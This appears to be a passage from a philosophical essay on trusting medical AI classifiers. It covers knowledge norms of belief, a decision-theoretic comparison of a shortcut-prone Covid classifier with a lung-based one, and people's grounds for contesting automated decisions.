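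Peters is right that Koskinen's requirement is too strong, but the example of the child gives his argument less support than it needs. The parents answer for a broken window by paying for it, not by vouching for the truth of what the child says, and a doctor who relies on a classifier needs someone who can vouch for its output. Developers who follow accepted procedures may not be able to do that. Testing on images held back from the same collection was an accepted procedure, and a classifier that used the shoulders would have passed. Peters admits that the checks on AI systems may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists, and he calls for shared rules on recording design choices and auditing systems.

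Someone could vouch for a Covid classifier without following every calculation inside it. A researcher who had moved the shoulders, swapped the letters and tested the classifier on matched patients could tell the doctor that none of these features changed its outputs. The doctor would then rely on ordinary testimony from a person who had the evidence and could answer her questions about it.

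## What follows for trusting model outputs

A doctor with good reasons to use a classifier still has to decide how much to rely on each output. She might order a laboratory test in response, or conclude without further testing that the patient has Covid. People call both of these trust, and they also use the word for confidence in a friend who means them well.

### Relying, believing and moral trust

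Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. A hospital can rely on a classifier without anyone believing its outputs, for instance when it uses them to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first. If most "ill" outputs are right, this is a sensible way to order the queue.

Vandenburgh has in mind trust in the classifier as a source of belief. A doctor who trusts it in this way takes its output to settle whether the patient is ill.

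Trust between people usually involves reliance plus what Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. If a friend reveals your secret, you can feel betrayed and expect an apology, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a car that won't start. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in this sense. Some think we trust its designers instead, while others define trust as relying on something without monitoring it, which requires no goodwill.

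An algorithm can deserve trust as a source of belief without deserving moral trust, and vice versa. Vandenburgh imagines a hospital that designs an algorithm to maximise its profits, but the algorithm happens to give diagnoses worth believing. Conversely, well-meaning developers can build a classifier that relies on the shoulders as a shortcut.

Trust is also different from trustworthiness. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her because they didn't know this, but she wasn't trustworthy. A doctor who has never heard of shortcuts could similarly trust a classifier that relies on them.

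Past success can make such a mistake harder to correct. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes "paradigmatic trust", in which someone stops assessing a source after earlier assessments have gone well. This saves effort, but if the classifier relies on a shortcut, the correlation behind it may break after people have stopped checking.

### Vandenburgh's argument

Vandenburgh's case for requiring knowledge runs as follows:

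1. To trust an output is to treat it as sufficient for belief.
2. People should believe only what they know.
3. A system is trustworthy only if its users can properly believe its outputs.
4. So a system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

The first premise is a definition that limits the conclusion. It does not cover a hospital that uses the classifier only to set the order of the queue.

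The conclusion is also more reasonable if it requires only that users can normally know an output is correct when it is correct. Nobody can know something false, so if users had to be able to know that every output was correct, only a system that never made mistakes would be trustworthy, and no human radiologist would meet that standard either.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which philosophers call the knowledge norm of belief. Vandenburgh supports it with the Blue Bus case, in which the company's share of the buses isn't enough to justify punishing it or ending the search for witnesses. A common explanation is that both require knowledge.

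The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out Timothy Williamson's defence of the norm that people should believe only what they know. He suggests that believing something is, roughly, treating it as if you knew it, so a belief that falls short of knowledge is "a kind of botched knowing". He also compares belief with assertion. It would be absurd for a doctor to tell a patient, "You have Covid, but I don't know that you do", even though both halves could be true. The absurdity makes sense if people should assert only what they know. Believing something is a little like asserting it to yourself, so the same norm may apply to belief.

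Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, argue similarly that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. In one of their examples, someone has a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize and sells it for a cent because "it will lose". That is bad reasoning even if the ticket does lose, and their explanation is that the seller didn't know it would.

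Probability could explain the same verdict, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. But Hawthorne and Stanley have a better example, in which a doctor is right to perform a dangerous operation because it is worth the risk, but wrong to do so on the grounds that the patient won't die. The probabilities and stakes explain why the operation is a good idea, but not what is wrong with the doctor's reason.

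### Is justified belief enough?

Littlejohn's *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action* (2009) reports that many epistemologists want to replace the knowledge rule, which says we should treat something as a reason for action only if we know it, with a rule based on justification. His *Must we act only on what we know?* (2009) argues that people may treat something as a reason even if they don't know it to be true.

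Gettier cases are among the main counterexamples, and the clinic's unaware doctor, who assumes that the classifier examines the lungs, may be in one. If she isolates a patient who is in fact ill, she does not seem to have done anything wrong.

Hawthorne and Stanley would reply that she has broken the rule but has a good excuse. They point out that we don't always accept justified belief even as an excuse. In their example, Mordechai goes missing in a war, and after five years his wife Hannah reasonably assumes he is dead and remarries. When he returns, he can complain that she didn't know he was dead. But his complaint may have more to do with the marriage than with standards for belief. Critics also object that the appeal to excuses could protect almost any strict rule from counterexamples.

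The doctor isn't to blame whichever side is right, but that leaves open whether the classifier deserved her trust. Alemi's patients may have been justified in believing what she told them, but that didn't make her trustworthy. Vandenburgh's conclusion might therefore hold without the knowledge norm, though he would need another reason to think a trustworthy source must provide knowledge.

### Acting on probabilities

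A different objection is that we often have to act without knowing or even believing that we are right. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that all we can reasonably do is consider the evidence and choose an option with a fairly high chance of success and fairly minor downsides.

Hawthorne and Stanley accept that we can act on probabilities if we know what they are. A doctor who knows that a patient probably has Covid might isolate him and order a test. If she believes outright that he has Covid, she may tell him so and stop looking for another cause of his symptoms.

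The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people can sensibly act on the probability they assign to something without knowing what that probability is. Hawthorne and Stanley can partly answer this because they also allow people to act on the facts behind a probability. For example, a driver can turn left because three out of five people pointed that way. The doctor at the original clinic could act on the fact that 190 of the last 230 patients with the marker were ill. But that fact is a good guide to today's patient only if the marker is still associated with illness.

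### Choosing between two classifiers

Suppose the clinic can use either its marker classifier or a new one that examines the lungs. The marker classifier is 95% accurate while the marker goes with illness and 66.2% accurate if the correlation breaks. The lung classifier is 89% accurate either way. If *p* is the probability that the correlation has broken, the marker classifier's expected accuracy, as a percentage, is

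95(1 − *p*) + 66.2*p* = 95 − 28.8*p*

This is higher than 89 only if *p* is below 6 ÷ 28.8, or about 21%. A doctor who cares only about accuracy should use the marker classifier unless she thinks there is more than about a one-in-five chance that the correlation no longer holds.

But missed illnesses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the lung classifier misses 10 of the 200 who are ill and gives 100 false alarms. In the table, the less serious kind of mistake has a weight of 1.

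| | Marker, correlation intact | Marker, correlation broken | Lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed illnesses | 10 | 154 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 184 | 100 |
| Cost if both are equally bad | 50 | 338 | 110 |
| Cost if a missed illness is ten times as bad | 140 | 1,724 | 200 |
| Cost if a false alarm is ten times as bad | 410 | 1,994 | 1,010 |

If a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be with a dangerous infection, the marker classifier is the better choice only if the chance of a break is below about 4%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed illness, perhaps because the treatment is harmful, the threshold rises to about 38%.

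The lung classifier's accuracy doesn't determine these figures. If it missed 30 ill patients and gave 80 false alarms, it would still be 89% accurate, but the 4% would become 15% if missed illnesses do serious harm. As Grote and colleagues point out, how much accuracy a system can acceptably lose in deployment depends on how harmful its errors are.

It is less clear what knowledge adds to the calculation. The unaware doctor doesn't consider that the correlation could break, so she compares 95% with 89% and chooses the marker classifier. Hawthorne and Stanley assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows, so a doctor who knows that the staff haven't changed how they choose rooms can ignore the column for a broken correlation.

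We can calculate how much it helps the doctor to ask the staff whether there has been a break. Suppose the chance of a break is 10% and a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm is about 298 for the marker classifier and 200 for the lung classifier, so without asking, she should use the lung classifier. If she asks, there is a 90% chance that she can use the marker classifier, with an expected harm of 140, and otherwise she can use the lung classifier. The average harm falls to 146, so asking is worth as much as avoiding 54 false alarms.

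But she doesn't need to know that the staff are right. If their answer left a 1% chance of a break, the marker classifier would cost about 156, which is still less than 200. She needs only probabilities for this calculation, but she needs some knowledge to estimate them, because the classifier's past accuracy doesn't show how likely the staff are to change their system.

The lung classifier can be the better choice without being a source of knowledge. It uses the right part of the image, but 100 of its 290 "ill" outputs are wrong, so the doctor shouldn't believe an "ill" output without further evidence.

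### When an output can end an inquiry

Suppose a laboratory test is always right and does a fifth as much harm as a false alarm, while a missed illness still does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, testing all 290 patients with an "ill" output from the lung classifier would add 58 units and prevent 100 units from false alarms. Testing the 710 patients with a "healthy" output would add 142 units and prevent 100 units from missed illnesses. An "ill" output should therefore prompt a test, but a "healthy" one normally shouldn't.

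A doctor who doesn't test a patient further after a model outputs "healthy" may still not know that the patient is healthy. She might stop because another test isn't worth the cost or because she regards the question as settled, and only the second reason requires her to believe the output. If she stopped because of the cost, she should write "no further test" in the patient's record instead of "no Covid", and test him if he gets worse.

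Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that if you know something, it is proper not to inquire into it further. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, a similar principle leads them to conclude that two people with equally good evidence can differ in what they know, because a mistake would be worse for one of them. On this view, a doctor might know from a model's output that a patient has Covid when she is deciding whether he should rest at home, but not when she is deciding whether to put him on a ward with other Covid patients, where he could catch it if the output is wrong.

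Or perhaps she knows in both cases but should still check in the second. A nurse who knows a patient's name reads his wristband before giving him blood, because the check is easy and a mistake could kill him. If this is right, knowing something is not always enough reason to stop checking it.

A doctor should also investigate further when she has evidence against an output. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that it is irrational to defer to a system that doesn't account for defeaters a competent person would recognise. If a patient is grey and breathless but the output is "healthy", the doctor should order a test, even though she wouldn't for most patients with that output.

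Doctors can accept the right outputs from a classifier without using it well. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that researchers often measure whether users accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which doesn't reveal what they base their reliance on. A doctor who accepted the clinic's 190 correct "ill" outputs and rejected the 40 incorrect ones would get a perfect score even if she had been guessing.

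### The claims of the person affected

Patients and job applicants may care about more than whether an output is correct. Vandenburgh says people can reasonably object when an algorithm makes decisions about them based on the wrong features. He mentions this alongside his argument about knowledge, but the objection doesn't always depend on what the user knows.

Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses what people need to challenge an automated decision. One example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. His personality test results counted against him when he applied for low-skill service jobs, although reports from previous jobs showed that his condition hadn't affected his work. In an imaginary case, Kenji would have got a job with another year's experience, but also if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that he can challenge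 the decision because of the second fact, even if his inexperience would have been easier to change.

A claim like Kenji's doesn't depend on the employer's lack of knowledge. Suppose a manager knows that an applicant is pregnant and will soon need several months' leave, and rejects her for that reason. The applicant still has a complaint. Conversely, a doctor who orders a harmless test because of the marker doesn't yet know whether the patient is ill, but the patient has little to complain about.

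Other claims do depend on whether the user is entitled to believe the output. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's system classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so diet is a reasonable feature to use. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the system is 95% accurate, he has to show that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. His diagnosis is a defeater, so the hospital should stop relying on the output once it learns of the diagnosis. The hospital could answer his complaint with better evidence about his risk, whereas better evidence about Kenji's future performance wouldn't make it acceptable to reject him for his race.

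So a causal shortcut can be a fair basis for a decision, and avoiding shortcuts doesn't guarantee fairness. In the original clinic, the marker is there because the patient looked unwell, which is a fair reason to examine him. He could still object if the doctor told him that his X-ray showed lung disease.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. To start a review, a person needs to show only a serious possibility of error. A patient who discovered that the system's output for him depended on the marker would meet that standard, but not the standard for overturning the decision.

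Few patients would know to ask about the marker. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test several changes they choose themselves, with help from a case worker who understands the system. The number of tests would have to be limited, because the answers could reveal private information or let someone reconstruct the system.
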